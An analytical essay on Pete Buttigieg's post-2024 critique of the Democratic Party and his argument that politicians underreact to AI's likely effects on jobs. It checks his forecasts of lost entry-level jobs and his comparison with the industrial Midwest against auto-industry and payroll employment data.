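# Pete Buttigieg's case for putting AI disruption at the center of Democratic politics

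## Buttigieg and the Democratic Party after the 2024 defeat

Pete Buttigieg is a Democratic politician who ran for president in 2020 and then served as secretary of transportation under Joe Biden. In June and July 2025 he began to argue that American politicians, including those in his own party, were doing too little and moving too slowly to address the change he expected from artificial intelligence. He wanted them to treat AI as a matter of work, wealth and everyday life as well as a technology to regulate. This argument was part of his broader complaint, after the Democrats lost to Donald Trump in 2024, that the party had come to defend arrangements that no longer worked for many people.

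Buttigieg, now 44, worked as a consultant at McKinsey before serving as mayor of South Bend, Indiana, from 2012 to 2020. He spent seven months of his mayoralty in Afghanistan as a Navy Reserve intelligence officer. In 2020 he narrowly won the Iowa caucuses, finished fourth in South Carolina, where few Black voters backed him, and left the race. He ran the Department of Transportation from February 2021 to January 2025. By then he had moved to Michigan, where senior Democrats, including Senate leader Chuck Schumer, urged him to run for office in 2026, but he declined to run for senator or governor. Thompson and Otterbein (2026), in *Buttigieg gambles on a different path for 2028*, write that he wanted more time at home with his husband and young twins and thought he could get his message out without a Senate seat. They call the choice a gamble because it left him with a thin résumé for a presidential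 candidate.

Buttigieg had not declared for 2028 by late November 2026. That August he said he was "more inclined than not" to run, according to WJR's *Buttigieg On Potential Presidential Run* (2026), and a few weeks later he told reporters in South Carolina that he had not made a final decision. The Los Angeles Times, excerpted in Political Wire's *Buoyed by Midterms, Democrats Start Looking to 2028* (2026), reported on November 22 that top Democrats had yet to announce. Most contenders planned to wait until January at the earliest, according to MS NOW's reporting in Political Wire's *Inside the Democrats' 2028 Shadow Campaigns* (2026). His criticism of the party is therefore also a probable candidate's pitch, and some of it helps him by distancing him from an unpopular administration in which he served.

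### Why he thinks the party lost

Buttigieg's main criticism of Democrats is that they were too attached to "a status quo that has been failing us", which he gave as one reason for their 2024 defeat. He made the criticism in a late July 2025 interview in New York, reported in NPR's *Pete Buttigieg warns Democrats can't go back to status quo*.

Buttigieg explained Trump's appeal on September 17, 2025, in a live podcast taping with the journalist Kara Swisher at the University of Michigan, which the Ford School transcribed in full (*Pete Buttigieg & Kara Swisher*, 2025). He said that an American born in the same year as his mother had a 90 percent chance of ending up better off than their parents, while someone born in 1982, as he was, had even odds. He argued that people who have seen little but policy failure stop comparing candidates on left and right and start asking who looks most likely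 to burn the system down, which in 2024 was Trump. Two months later in Austin, Baptist News Global reported, he added that a movement like Trump's "doesn't find fertile ground in places where things are working".

The mobility figures are sound and closely match those the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues published in 2016. About 90 percent of children born in 1940 went on to earn more than their parents, against about half of those born in the 1980s. Buttigieg's remark in Austin that anyone younger than him is "under water" goes beyond that research, which stopped with people born in 1984. The link between declining mobility and the 2024 result is harder to establish. Governing parties lost ground in nearly every rich democracy that voted that year, which points to post-pandemic inflation as much as to a forty-year decline. The two explanations are compatible, since inflation probably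 does more political damage among people who already feel stuck, but Buttigieg offers no way to tell how much each mattered.

His second charge is that Democrats had been "slow to understand the changes in how people get their information", as he said in the same July interview, quoted in NPR's *The Democratic Party is still trying to figure out its message* (2025). He told Swisher that fellow Democrats used to criticize him for appearing on Fox News because he was helping its business. He said that most people younger than him get little of their news from television, and that many listen to three-hour podcasts, which campaign consultants advise candidates to avoid because nobody can stay on script for that long. He also conceded that the right had worked hard, and sometimes more efficiently, at getting its messages to young people. He thought his own side's worst mistake was to assume that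 young people would vote Democratic because of their age.

At the Texas Tribune Festival in Austin on November 14, 2025, Buttigieg told Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, that the party "got sucked in" to a conversation about identity. According to The Texas Tribune, he argued that if a party suggests that what it can do for people depends on the group they belong to, it ends up with a separate message for each group and no story that holds for everybody. It also loses many voters inside the groups it meant to address, he argued. He said he did not want to weaken the party's commitment to racial and economic justice, but wanted the party to start from shared problems such as the cost of housing and health care.

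Buttigieg cites Trump's 2024 gains among young men and voters of color, which fit this account. But Kamala Harris, the nominee, said fairly little about identity in her campaign, so the charge describes the Democratic primary of 2019 and 2020 better than the 2024 general election. Buttigieg seems to accept this, since when he returned to the subject in 2026, he spoke of a pressure on "all of us who were running in 2019".

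Buttigieg also thinks the party is often too cautious. When Swisher asked him whether it was, he answered "Often, yeah", and again gave the example of Democrats' reluctance to enter unfriendly venues. Swisher then pressed him on his own caution, asking why nobody in the cabinet had told Biden not to run again. Buttigieg replied that nobody consulted the secretary of transportation on that decision. He also said that a short contest to replace Biden would probably have helped, though he had not thought so at the time. On Gaza, where he had drawn criticism for an evasive answer a few weeks earlier, he said he had been conscious of how much pain the subject causes to people with different fears. These explanations are reasonable, but they also show that he was more willing to speak in unfriendly venues than to break with his party's leadership, and reluctance to break with the leadership is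 probably the form of caution that hurt Democrats most in 2024.

### The case against restoration

If the old arrangements helped bring Trump to power, putting them back would be a mistake, even where Trump was wrong to destroy them. Buttigieg calls the aim of putting them back "restoration". NPR noted that many Democrats had this aim when they returned to power in 2021 and saw their job as repairing what Trump's first term had damaged.

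Buttigieg's usual examples are two agencies that the second Trump administration attacked in 2025. The administration dismantled USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, within months. The Department of Education, which funds and oversees schools and student loans, lost about half its staff. Buttigieg called the abrupt end of USAID "unconscionable" and said that children had died because of it. But he rejected the conclusion many Democrats would draw, that a future administration should "tape the pieces together" as they were. In his view, the destruction was wrong, but that doesn't mean the agencies were right as they stood in 2024, and whoever has to rebuild them can ask what they ought to look like.

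He returned to the same examples in an interview in Butte, Montana, which NOTUS published in June 2026 as *How the Biden Administration 'Radicalized' Pete Buttigieg*, and said somewhat more about USAID. He suggested that it was politically exposed as a freestanding agency and might be safer within the government's diplomatic and national security work, with a shared budget. The Trump administration made a structurally similar change in July 2025, when it moved the remaining aid programs into the State Department. The difference would be how much aid survived the move, and Buttigieg gave no figure for that. He said little about the Department of Education, only that it could use a serious overhaul.

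Buttigieg's principle is clearer than his designs, and he admits that he does not have "all the answers cooked out". He is also a little loose with dates. He told Swisher that many of the institutions Democrats defend date from the 1940s and 1950s, but USAID began in 1961 and the Department of Education in 1980. A more practical objection is that redesign takes time. A clinic that lost its American funding in 2025 needs the money back, wherever the agency sits in the government, and restoring a program before reforming it may help sooner. Buttigieg would presumably answer that the reform never comes. He has some grounds for thinking so. He told NOTUS that his department completed 20,000 projects, but that thousands more took much longer and cost much more than they should have, despite its efforts to speed them up within the existing rules.

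He said that experience "radicalized" him, though he also called himself "an ideological moderate" who had come to see a need for institutional change. The policies he listed are familiar center-left ones: paid parental leave, a higher minimum wage, and a public health insurance option. But he wants drastic changes to the institutions that are supposed to deliver them. He thinks the executive branch defers too much to its own procedures, Congress has become partly a rubber stamp and partly a "content farm", and the Supreme Court is far out of line with what Americans expect of it. He wants the executive to become stronger at confronting inequality and corporate misconduct, and weaker at surveillance and restricting speech.

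He had already told Swisher that the country should abolish the Electoral College, expand the Supreme Court and end gerrymandering, and that his first constitutional amendment would undo *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations and unions to spend on elections. In August 2026 he linked political reform to household economics in a speech to a church audience in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He said the "kitchen table" cannot improve without reform of the political floor it stands on, according to Associated Press' *Pete Buttigieg returns to South Carolina* (2026).

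Constitutional reform would be slow. An amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, and Buttigieg himself says the country has not passed a substantive one in fifty years. Voters who want cheaper housing would be waiting on reforms that may never arrive. He also has a short-term program of simple bills on popular measures, such as paid leave, that would either pass or put Republicans on record against them. But that program does not depend on the deeper reforms, which somewhat weakens the claim that kitchen-table issues cannot improve until the political system does.

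Before the 2026 midterms, he also worried that a good result would tempt Democrats back to trying to restore the old order. He told NOTUS that the party could win one election on anger at Trump, but that this would not show that voters endorsed its plans for governing. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. A week later, in *Announcing NEXT*, Buttigieg (2026) presented a book due in January 2027 and repeated that the country "can't just return to the old status quo".

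### Other Democratic explanations

In 2025, Buttigieg was one of many Democrats explaining the 2024 defeat, often on podcasts. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a more populist party that would attack the parts of the political system that fail most people and fight the Trump administration more loudly. Buttigieg sometimes used similar language. In July he said Democrats should name the "forces, entities, people, often corporations" that stand in the way of a better life.

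The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson offered a different account in their book *Abundance*, arguing that progressive rules and procedures had made it hard for progressive governments to build things, including housing and transport. Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, told NOTUS that the book "captured a lot of things" he had experienced, but he thought it covered only part of the problem. Faster procedures would leave the distribution of economic and political power much as it was, and he wanted "much bigger and much deeper" changes to it.

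Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, campaigned on the cost of living and won the Democratic primary for mayor of New York in June 2025 and the election that November. Buttigieg did not endorse him. In September 2025, Buttigieg told Swisher that Mamdani was "absolutely right to be relentlessly focused on affordability" and praised his readiness to campaign everywhere, but said that some of Mamdani's past statements would be "pretty toxic" in Michigan. By June 2026, Buttigieg was citing Mamdani's victory to argue that the left-to-center scale explains less than people think, since Democrats who won in very different places had all focused on affordability and talked to anyone who would listen.

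This generosity makes his own position harder to define. He agrees with the populists about corporate power, with Klein and Thompson about red tape, and with Mamdani about prices. He adds that worn-out institutions are a common cause of these problems. He was less isolated on restoration than he sometimes implied. In July 2025, NPR found a growing consensus among Democratic officeholders against reflexively undoing everything Trump had done. A year later, Buttigieg replied that audiences readily grasp the point but that the party's organizations have more trouble with it, because they built their habits and staff around the older way of working.

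### AI in American politics in mid-2025

Buttigieg brought AI into this debate in a June 2025 post and again in the July interview with NPR. Washington had done little about AI. Congress had passed no general law on it, and Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on the subject on his first day back in office. The most notable new federal statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, dealt only with the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

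The states were moving faster. All fifty considered AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred measures adopted in 38 states. Many were narrow, covering matters such as faked political ads. Colorado had gone further in 2024 with a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, through a budget bill that the House passed by a single vote on May 22, 2025. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and much of the technology industry, said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents said the ban would leave AI with almost no rules because there was no federal law to replace the state laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors objected.

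In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill. A late compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, but it collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated it, withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. The fight was over which governments could regulate AI, and neither chamber voted that summer on how to help people whose jobs AI might take.

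## Why he says politics is underreacting to AI

Buttigieg thought politicians were neglecting the question of how to help people whose jobs AI might take, though he had only recently come to it himself. His ideas about AI were modest in early 2024, when he took questions as transportation secretary from students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Artificial Intelligence is here to stay*, he suggested using it for emails and other administrative work, and mused that driverless cars might free some of the space that cities give to parking. When he asked who in the audience was "on team hopeful", more than half raised their hands. He replied "I hope you're right", which suggests he had some doubts.

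By the spring of 2025 he was talking about AI in much grander terms, though only in passing. At an education summit in San Diego that April, Linda McMahon, Trump's education secretary, had repeatedly said "A1" when she meant AI. On May 6, Buttigieg told the MSNBC host Jen Psaki that he loved A1 steak sauce, but that AI, unlike the sauce, was among "the most important things confronting humanity right now." Mediaite's *Pete Buttigieg Roasts Trump Education Secretary’s AI-‘A1’ Confusion* has the full quotation. He was criticizing the competence of Trump's cabinet and didn't explain why AI mattered so much.

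Buttigieg wrote in a short Substack post on June 24, *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, that he had spent the previous few weeks studying AI and the people working on it, and had concluded that the country was "dangerously underprepared". A month later he made much the same argument to Steve Inskeep, a host of NPR's Morning Edition, but said more about jobs. Inskeep published an edited text of that part of their conversation as *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*.

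AI improved a great deal between the Pittsburgh visit and the post, so Buttigieg had good reason to change his mind. But a few weeks of study is a weak basis for some of his claims, and he did not say whom he had talked to or what he had read.

### The argument and its support

Put in order, the argument of the post and the interview runs as follows:

1. AI will change human life about as much as the Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution did, but within years instead of generations.
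2. The change will reach people's work and wealth, their power as citizens and their sense of belonging.
3. Politicians should therefore treat AI as an issue of everyday life more than as a technology issue.
4. Whether people end up better or worse off depends on political choices.
5. Neither the president nor the opposition has made clear what its AI policy is.
6. Managing the change may therefore soon be the most important task of a president.

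Buttigieg cited no studies, data or experts in the post. In the interview he added a forecast about entry-level jobs, also without giving a source.

Buttigieg's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution most needs support, because the urgency of the rest of his argument depends on how large and how fast the change is. He wrote that some of the effects would probably arrive in three to five years, and that daily life would change in less time than a student spends in high school, but he did not say why he chose those dates. He also misdated the Industrial Revolution, telling Inskeep that it happened before the United States existed. It had barely begun in Britain by 1776 and reached America later. Industry spread slowly enough that governments had decades to respond with public schools, factory laws and pensions. AI's speed would make it different, because a change of that size in four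 years would leave governments no such time.

He has since become less certain. In an interview for Harvard Political Review's *The New American Era* before the 2026 midterms, he said nobody knows how much change is coming or how quickly, though he still thought it might come soon enough to affect the job prospects of students then in college. This position is easier to defend and still supports most of the case for preparing, since a government that sees even a one in four chance of such a change ought to have a plan. It supports the charge that politicians are "profoundly underreacting" less strongly, because how much they are underreacting depends on how likely the change is.

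Whether politics is underreacting also depends on what an adequate reaction would look like, and the post is vague about that. Buttigieg asked for at least as much "economic and political imagination" as the country needed to deal with the everyday effects of the Great Depression, the Second World War, electricity and the Internet. These are very different standards. The Depression led to Social Security and a federal minimum wage, while Congress mostly left the Internet alone during its early growth.

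Buttigieg developed only part of his list of what AI will change. He said a good deal about work and wealth, and he connected power to them through his fear that AI will put more wealth and power into fewer hands. He gave no example of how AI would affect citizenship or belonging. This gap in the post doesn't much weaken his argument, since a large change in work would be enough to make AI an issue of everyday life.

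He gave a better reason for framing the issue around everyday life rather than technology. He told Inskeep that safety regulation is important, but that displacement is "not a question of how you regulate a piece of technology". If a company builds an AI system that keeps accounts without error, passes every safety test and never leaks a customer's data, the bookkeepers it replaces are still out of work, and no rule about how to build or test the system would help them. But safety regulation and displacement overlap more than he suggested. A rule on whether driverless trucks must carry a human driver is safety regulation, and it also affects how many truckers keep their jobs. Buttigieg knows this kind of rule well, because the department he led regulated trucks and their drivers.

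He contrasted two futures to show that the outcome depends on politics. In one, people work a shorter week and have more money. In the other, AI further concentrates wealth and power. He remarked that people had heard the happier promise before and that "often the opposite has happened". Comparing countries would have strengthened his point. The United States and Western Europe adopted much the same computers, yet inequality rose faster in the United States, which suggests that taxes, wage bargaining and other policies matter a great deal. His claim that politics can decide the outcome is harder to reconcile with how fast he thinks AI is advancing. He thinks nobody can stop its development, so the choices he has in mind are mostly about who gains from it. Congress often takes years to pass a major law, but it would have to make these choices almost at once.

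Buttigieg's complaint about the two parties is half right. Both had policies on AI, but neither had a plan for large-scale job displacement. Trump's general direction was fairly clear by June 2025: he wanted American companies to build AI quickly, with few rules. A month after Buttigieg's post, the administration published an action plan that dealt mainly with deregulation, data centers and exports, and offered workers some retraining and research on the job market. The Democrats had Biden's 2023 executive order, which told federal departments to look into the risks and uses of AI. Buttigieg had sat in the cabinet that carried it out. Inskeep made a similar complaint about Congress, where many members had in 2022 called AI the most important issue of their lifetimes but had done little since.

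A week after the interview aired, Inskeep played Buttigieg's warning to Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied AI's effects on call centers and other workplaces. In NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025), Brynjolfsson called Buttigieg "spot on" and said very little attention was going to how the economy could adapt. He contrasted the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI's capabilities with the very small effort to make sure that many people share in the gains. Brynjolfsson is optimistic about AI, expects much higher productivity and noted that new jobs were also appearing, so his agreement carries more weight than a pessimist's would. He agreed that the problem was being neglected, but did not endorse the comparison with the Enlightenment or a date.

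Buttigieg was most careful about the presidency, writing only that the pace of change "raises the likelihood" that AI will soon be the main challenge for world leaders. His three-to-five-year timeline, counted from June 2025, runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If he was right, some of the disruption will come under Trump, and a Democrat who waits for the White House before preparing a response will be late. That supports his demand for urgency, but it also means the work falls largely to current officeholders, a group that does not include Buttigieg.

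### Preparing for the wrong country

A call to put AI at the center of Democratic politics is a fair summary of Buttigieg's argument, but his own words about the party were more limited. He wrote that "we" are underprepared, meaning American society, especially the political and policy world and "certainly including the Democratic Party". He called for "urgent political attention". In July he told Inskeep that his party was "vulnerable to the temptation to fight the last war", meaning the last campaign.

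Buttigieg has written that good politics puts everyday life at the heart of its thinking, and that AI is about to change everyday life more than anything has in generations. The idea that AI should be central to politics is an inference from those two claims, and he has not always drawn it himself. When the Harvard Political Review asked him for the most important issue facing Americans, he named affordability and, underneath it, whether government can function and respond to people. AI came up later, when the interviewer asked about it.

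AI gives Buttigieg another reason to reject restoring the old institutions. His usual reason is that they were already failing people in 2024. Even if most agencies worked well enough until Trump attacked them, as a Democrat could argue, institutions that suited the country in 2024 may not suit one in which AI does much of the work. Buttigieg came close to saying this in a lecture at Duke University. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, he said the country would face "an enormous set of tests" even if its political systems were working fine, and he counted AI among the defining challenges of the era, with climate change, disinformation and inequality. In an October 2025 interview with The New York Times (2025), he described the damage to federal institutions as a possible opening for Democrats and drew on his years in South Bend to talk about the threats from AI.

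He applies the same reasoning to campaigns. He told Inskeep that the country was already "dramatically different" from six months earlier, and that AI was about to change it much more. Even if Democrats work out exactly how they could have won in 2024, that answer may no longer fit the voters of 2028.

Buttigieg did not name an institution that AI would make out of date in the post or the NPR interview. Unemployment insurance is a plausible example. It pays people who have lost a job and have recent earnings, so a graduate who never finds a first job generally gets nothing. A Democratic administration that kept the program unchanged would do little for the young workers he worries about. The connection to AI is weak for other institutions. AI has almost no bearing on whether foreign aid should have its own agency, and Buttigieg was already calling for a larger Supreme Court and an end to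 the Electoral College in his 2020 campaign, when he was not making this argument about AI. The prospect of AI makes his case against restoration more urgent, but he would hold most of it without it.

### Jobs before catastrophe

People who work on AI safety worry most about catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help or powerful systems that humans can no longer control. Buttigieg called the physically dangerous and malicious effects of AI "obviously enormous" and said they would take great effort to manage. But he wanted to draw more attention to the economic and social effects, without claiming that losing jobs is worse than a catastrophe. He told Inskeep that the "apocalyptic scenarios" already "get talked about a lot" and that the economic effects could be "the most disruptive, the most quickly".

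There is a good case for this order, because a government should usually prepare first for the harm that will probably arrive first, and Buttigieg thought that harm would be economic. In Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, Warner, a Virginia senator and one of the better-informed members of Congress on technology, also singled out economic disruption over the next three to five years as the short-term problem, and said that neither government nor society was ready. Voters also understand unemployment without having to accept a theory about how AI might escape control, so a politician can build support around it sooner.

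Buttigieg's account of 2024 suggests a further reason, though he did not give it in the post or the interview. If people who see only policy failure vote for whoever seems most likely to burn the system down, mass displacement would produce many more such voters. The government they elected might then be unable to manage the catastrophic dangers.

How soon a harm arrives, however, is only one reason to put it first. A government that responds late to unemployment can still pay, retrain or hire people, though years will have been wasted, but it cannot undo a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. Safety work also has to start well before the danger appears, because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use once a company has released the model. Politicians talked about catastrophe a lot, but they had done little more about it than about jobs.

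An AI system that could do half of all entry-level jobs could do much of what a junior programmer or laboratory scientist does, and some people would use those abilities to attack computer networks or make weapons. If mass displacement is three or four years away, as Buttigieg predicted, some of the catastrophic dangers are probably about as close. It is hard to believe his forecast about jobs and also believe that catastrophe can wait. He did not quite say that it could, since he also wanted safety regulation. But voters give candidates only so much attention, and in 2025 he chose to focus on jobs.

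At first he got little attention for either. NPR picked out four key points from the July interview, and AI was not among them. They were the status quo, the Epstein files, the politics of fear, and whether a bearded man could become president. Inskeep wrote his own post about the AI warning because it was "less noticed" than the rest. He took Buttigieg to be worried about the growth of a power that democratic government cannot handle. That goes somewhat further than Buttigieg, who had said that AI would create new challenges for the next generation of leaders, and that even a president with Trump's concentrated power could not meet them "on today's terms".

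Some people who worried about AI safety saw Buttigieg as an ally. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Gregory Warner wrote that Inskeep's post had heartened him, and asked why anyone could hear such a warning and decide that the news was Epstein. Warner, who was working on a podcast about AI, set Buttigieg's words beside Elon Musk's warning to US governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization. But he quoted Buttigieg on the size and speed of the change and left out the sentences about jobs, which made Buttigieg's economic warning look much like Musk's.

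Another reader concerned with safety noticed the three-to-five-year window and the phrase "terrifying challenges", and wondered whether Buttigieg privately believed that AI would transform the world. He had said publicly that AI would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is roughly what people in the field mean by "transformative AI". The same reader guessed that he might also take catastrophic risk seriously. The post gave some support for that, but he didn't say so bluntly until more than a year later.

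On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Beeton (2026) reports in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* that at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, responded within a day by calling for legislation. Buttigieg responded that Sunday on NBC's Meet the Press, saying that "of course" AI "poses a threat to humanity" and calling for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation.

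These events count against his 2025 emphasis as a judgment about politics, because a warning of catastrophe brought so many Democrats out at once. They are much weaker evidence about which harm will come first, since Coxon was describing a disaster that had not happened. Buttigieg's complaint about speed still applied. In remarks that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted the same Sunday, he said he was shocked to hear House Speaker Mike Johnson warn against rushing, and called it "deeply dangerous" for Congress to "sit on its hands".

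## The forecast of lost jobs and the comparison with the industrial Midwest

Much of Buttigieg's urgency about jobs comes from two versions of one sentence in his July 2025 interview with Inskeep. In the audio that NPR replayed on August 5, he spoke of "whole categories of jobs where", in three or four years rather than 30 or 40, "half of the entry level jobs might not be there". In the text that Inskeep published, lightly edited for clarity, the sentence ends after "categories of jobs", and in the next one Buttigieg forecasts the loss of half of entry-level jobs in general.

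Buttigieg probably meant the narrower version, in which "where" limits the forecast to certain kinds of work. An editor is more likely to drop the word when breaking up a long spoken sentence than a transcriber is to add it. He again talked about categories a few weeks later in Traverse City, where he said that whole categories of professions would be "either wiped out or profoundly changed" in "like five" years, according to Michigan Public's *Pete Buttigieg on the Democratic Party, AI, and his political future* (2025). He did not name the categories on either occasion, and "profoundly changed" could cover almost any office job.

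NPR published the interview on July 28, 2025, so the deadline for the forecast is between July 2028 and July 2029. Buttigieg had given a window of three to five years in his June post but had not estimated how many jobs would be lost.

Buttigieg's number closely resembles one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two months earlier, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and includes the one Buttigieg gave. Unlike Amodei, Buttigieg did not limit his forecast to white-collar work or give an unemployment rate. He may well have taken the number from Amodei or from someone repeating it. If so, the two forecasts are not independent, and Amodei supported his with a scenario,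 not a calculation.

In that scenario, companies first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their remaining workers with AI. The first two steps would keep young people from getting their first jobs without causing any layoffs, so layoff figures alone would not be enough to test either forecast.

### What happened to the auto jobs

Buttigieg told Inskeep that AI's effect would resemble what he "lived through as a kid" in the industrial Midwest, where trade and automation took away many auto jobs in the 1990s. He expected AI to be "ten times, maybe 100 times more disruptive" because it would affect more kinds of work and do so faster.

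Buttigieg has the decade wrong. Employment at American carmakers rose from 271,400 in 1990 to 291,400 in 2000, and at auto parts makers from 653,000 to 839,500, according to the Department of Energy's *Fact #570* (2009). The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that parts makers in the Midwest added more than 56,000 jobs between 1992 and 1995 and almost 20,000 more by 2000, then lost more than 128,000, or 26.2 percent, by 2006. He turned 18 and left for college in 2000, so the steep decline came after his childhood.

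His memory is more accurate for assembly plants. Jobs in auto assembly fell from 463,000 in 1979 to 341,800 in 1998, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while jobs in parts grew. In Michigan, employment at vehicle makers fell from 91,300 in 1990 to 75,500 in 1996, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* series, but parts makers added more jobs than vehicle makers cut. A child in an assembly town could have seen a collapse while the industry as a whole was growing.

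Studebaker, once South Bend's largest employer, had stopped building cars there much earlier, in December 1963, eighteen years before Buttigieg was born. The city's population fell from about 132,000 in 1960 to about 101,000 in 2010, shortly before he became mayor. He connected his work reviving the city with the threat from AI when he spoke to David Leonhardt of The New York Times in October 2025. South Bend is a better example for him than the auto industry of the 1990s because it shows how long a place can take to recover from losing its main source of work. Half a century after the closure, the city was still deciding what to do with the old factory buildings.

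Automation was only one cause of the decline after 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists the 2001 recession, foreign competition and plants moving to other parts of the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturing Employment* puts more weight on the three big Detroit companies losing customers to imports and to foreign-owned plants in the United States. Those plants hired American workers, though often in other states, whereas jobs lost to AI might not go to workers in other states either.

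Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whom Inskeep interviewed afterwards, called the Midwest "a very apt analogy". He was thinking mainly of how the country gained from trade but then did a poor job of compensating the people it hurt. That part of the comparison doesn't depend on the decade or on how much of the damage automation did.

### Ten times, maybe a hundred times

The multiplier's meaning depends on which job loss it is applied to. One candidate is the 128,000 jobs lost at Midwest parts makers. Another is the loss across all Michigan factories, which lost over 323,000 jobs between 2000 and 2008, more than a third of their total, according to CEPR (2016), a think tank in Washington. A third candidate is the loss across the whole American auto industry, including parts, which had about 1.13 million workers in 2000. *How is U.S. Auto Manufacturing Really Doing?* (New Equipment Digest,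 2016) gives the industry's low as 623,300 workers in June 2009, a loss of roughly half a million. The table compares each loss with total US employment of about 160 million.

| Jobs lost | Number | Times 10 | Times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest auto parts, 2000–2006 | 128,000 | 1.3 million (0.8%) | 12.8 million (8%) |
| Michigan manufacturing, 2000–2008 | 323,000 | 3.2 million (2%) | 32 million (20%) |
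| US vehicles and parts, 2000–2009 | about 500,000 | 5 million (3%) | 50 million (31%) |

The results range from less than one percent of American jobs to nearly a third. By comparison, the country lost a little under 9 million jobs in the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. Ten times the auto losses would be fewer jobs than that on all three measures, and a hundred times would be more.

Read broadly, Buttigieg's forecast covers half of all entry-level jobs. Americans aged 16 to 24 hold about 20 million jobs. If all of those count as entry-level and half disappear, the loss is 10 million, or about 6 percent of employment. That is about 80 times the loss in Midwest auto parts and 20 times the loss in the national auto industry, so "ten times, maybe 100 times" is a reasonable description. If he meant half of the entry-level jobs in only some categories, the loss would be smaller and would depend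 on which categories he had in mind.

By the same rough arithmetic, unemployment would rise from about 4 percent to about 10, the bottom of Amodei's range, if all 10 million people stayed in the labor force and looked for work. But he was talking only about white-collar jobs, which are fewer. Unemployment wouldn't reach 10 percent, let alone 20, unless many older workers also lost their jobs.

Nearly all of the tenfold difference Buttigieg describes would have to come from job losses spreading across more of the economy. He can't have meant the share of jobs lost within an industry, since ten times 26 percent is more than all of them. Speed doesn't explain much of the difference either, because the Midwest parts makers cut jobs over six years, and three or four years is about twice as fast.

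But breadth also changes the kind of damage. Michigan, Ohio and Indiana had 44 percent of the country's auto workers, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007) found that auto parts jobs in the Midwest paid at least 30 percent more than elsewhere. When a plant closed, the town also lost its shops and tax base. If 10 million jobs disappeared evenly across the country, few towns would be hit as hard as the auto towns were. On the other hand, a laid-off auto worker could at least move somewhere employers were hiring, an option a graduate would not have in a national shortage of first jobs. These are different kinds of harm, but "a hundred times more disruptive" describes only a difference in amount.

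### What payroll records show so far

The best evidence on young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), first released in August 2025, a month after the NPR interview, and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

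They find no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Earlier research they cite, including work by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. In the other three groups, it has risen by about 10 percent. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, it would now be 110 for every 100 employed in 2022 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent.

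Firms did this mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI were not leaving or losing them more often than before, which fits the first steps of the scenario in Axios. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

There are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19 percent to AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample that goes back to 2018, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when they adjust for education, and to 8 when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. That last gap is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But AI is good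 at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so it may affect graduates more than other workers. If it does, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they are trying to measure.

The two kinds of occupation had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) leaves open whether the trend will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

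Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it is growing too slowly to match the forecast. It grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, and at that rate would reach about 28 percent in mid-2028 and 32 percent in mid-2029, well short of half. A constant rate is a poor assumption while AI is improving this quickly, and employment in some occupations has surely fallen further than the average. But for Buttigieg to be right about the whole exposed group, employment would have to start falling roughly two or three times as fast now.

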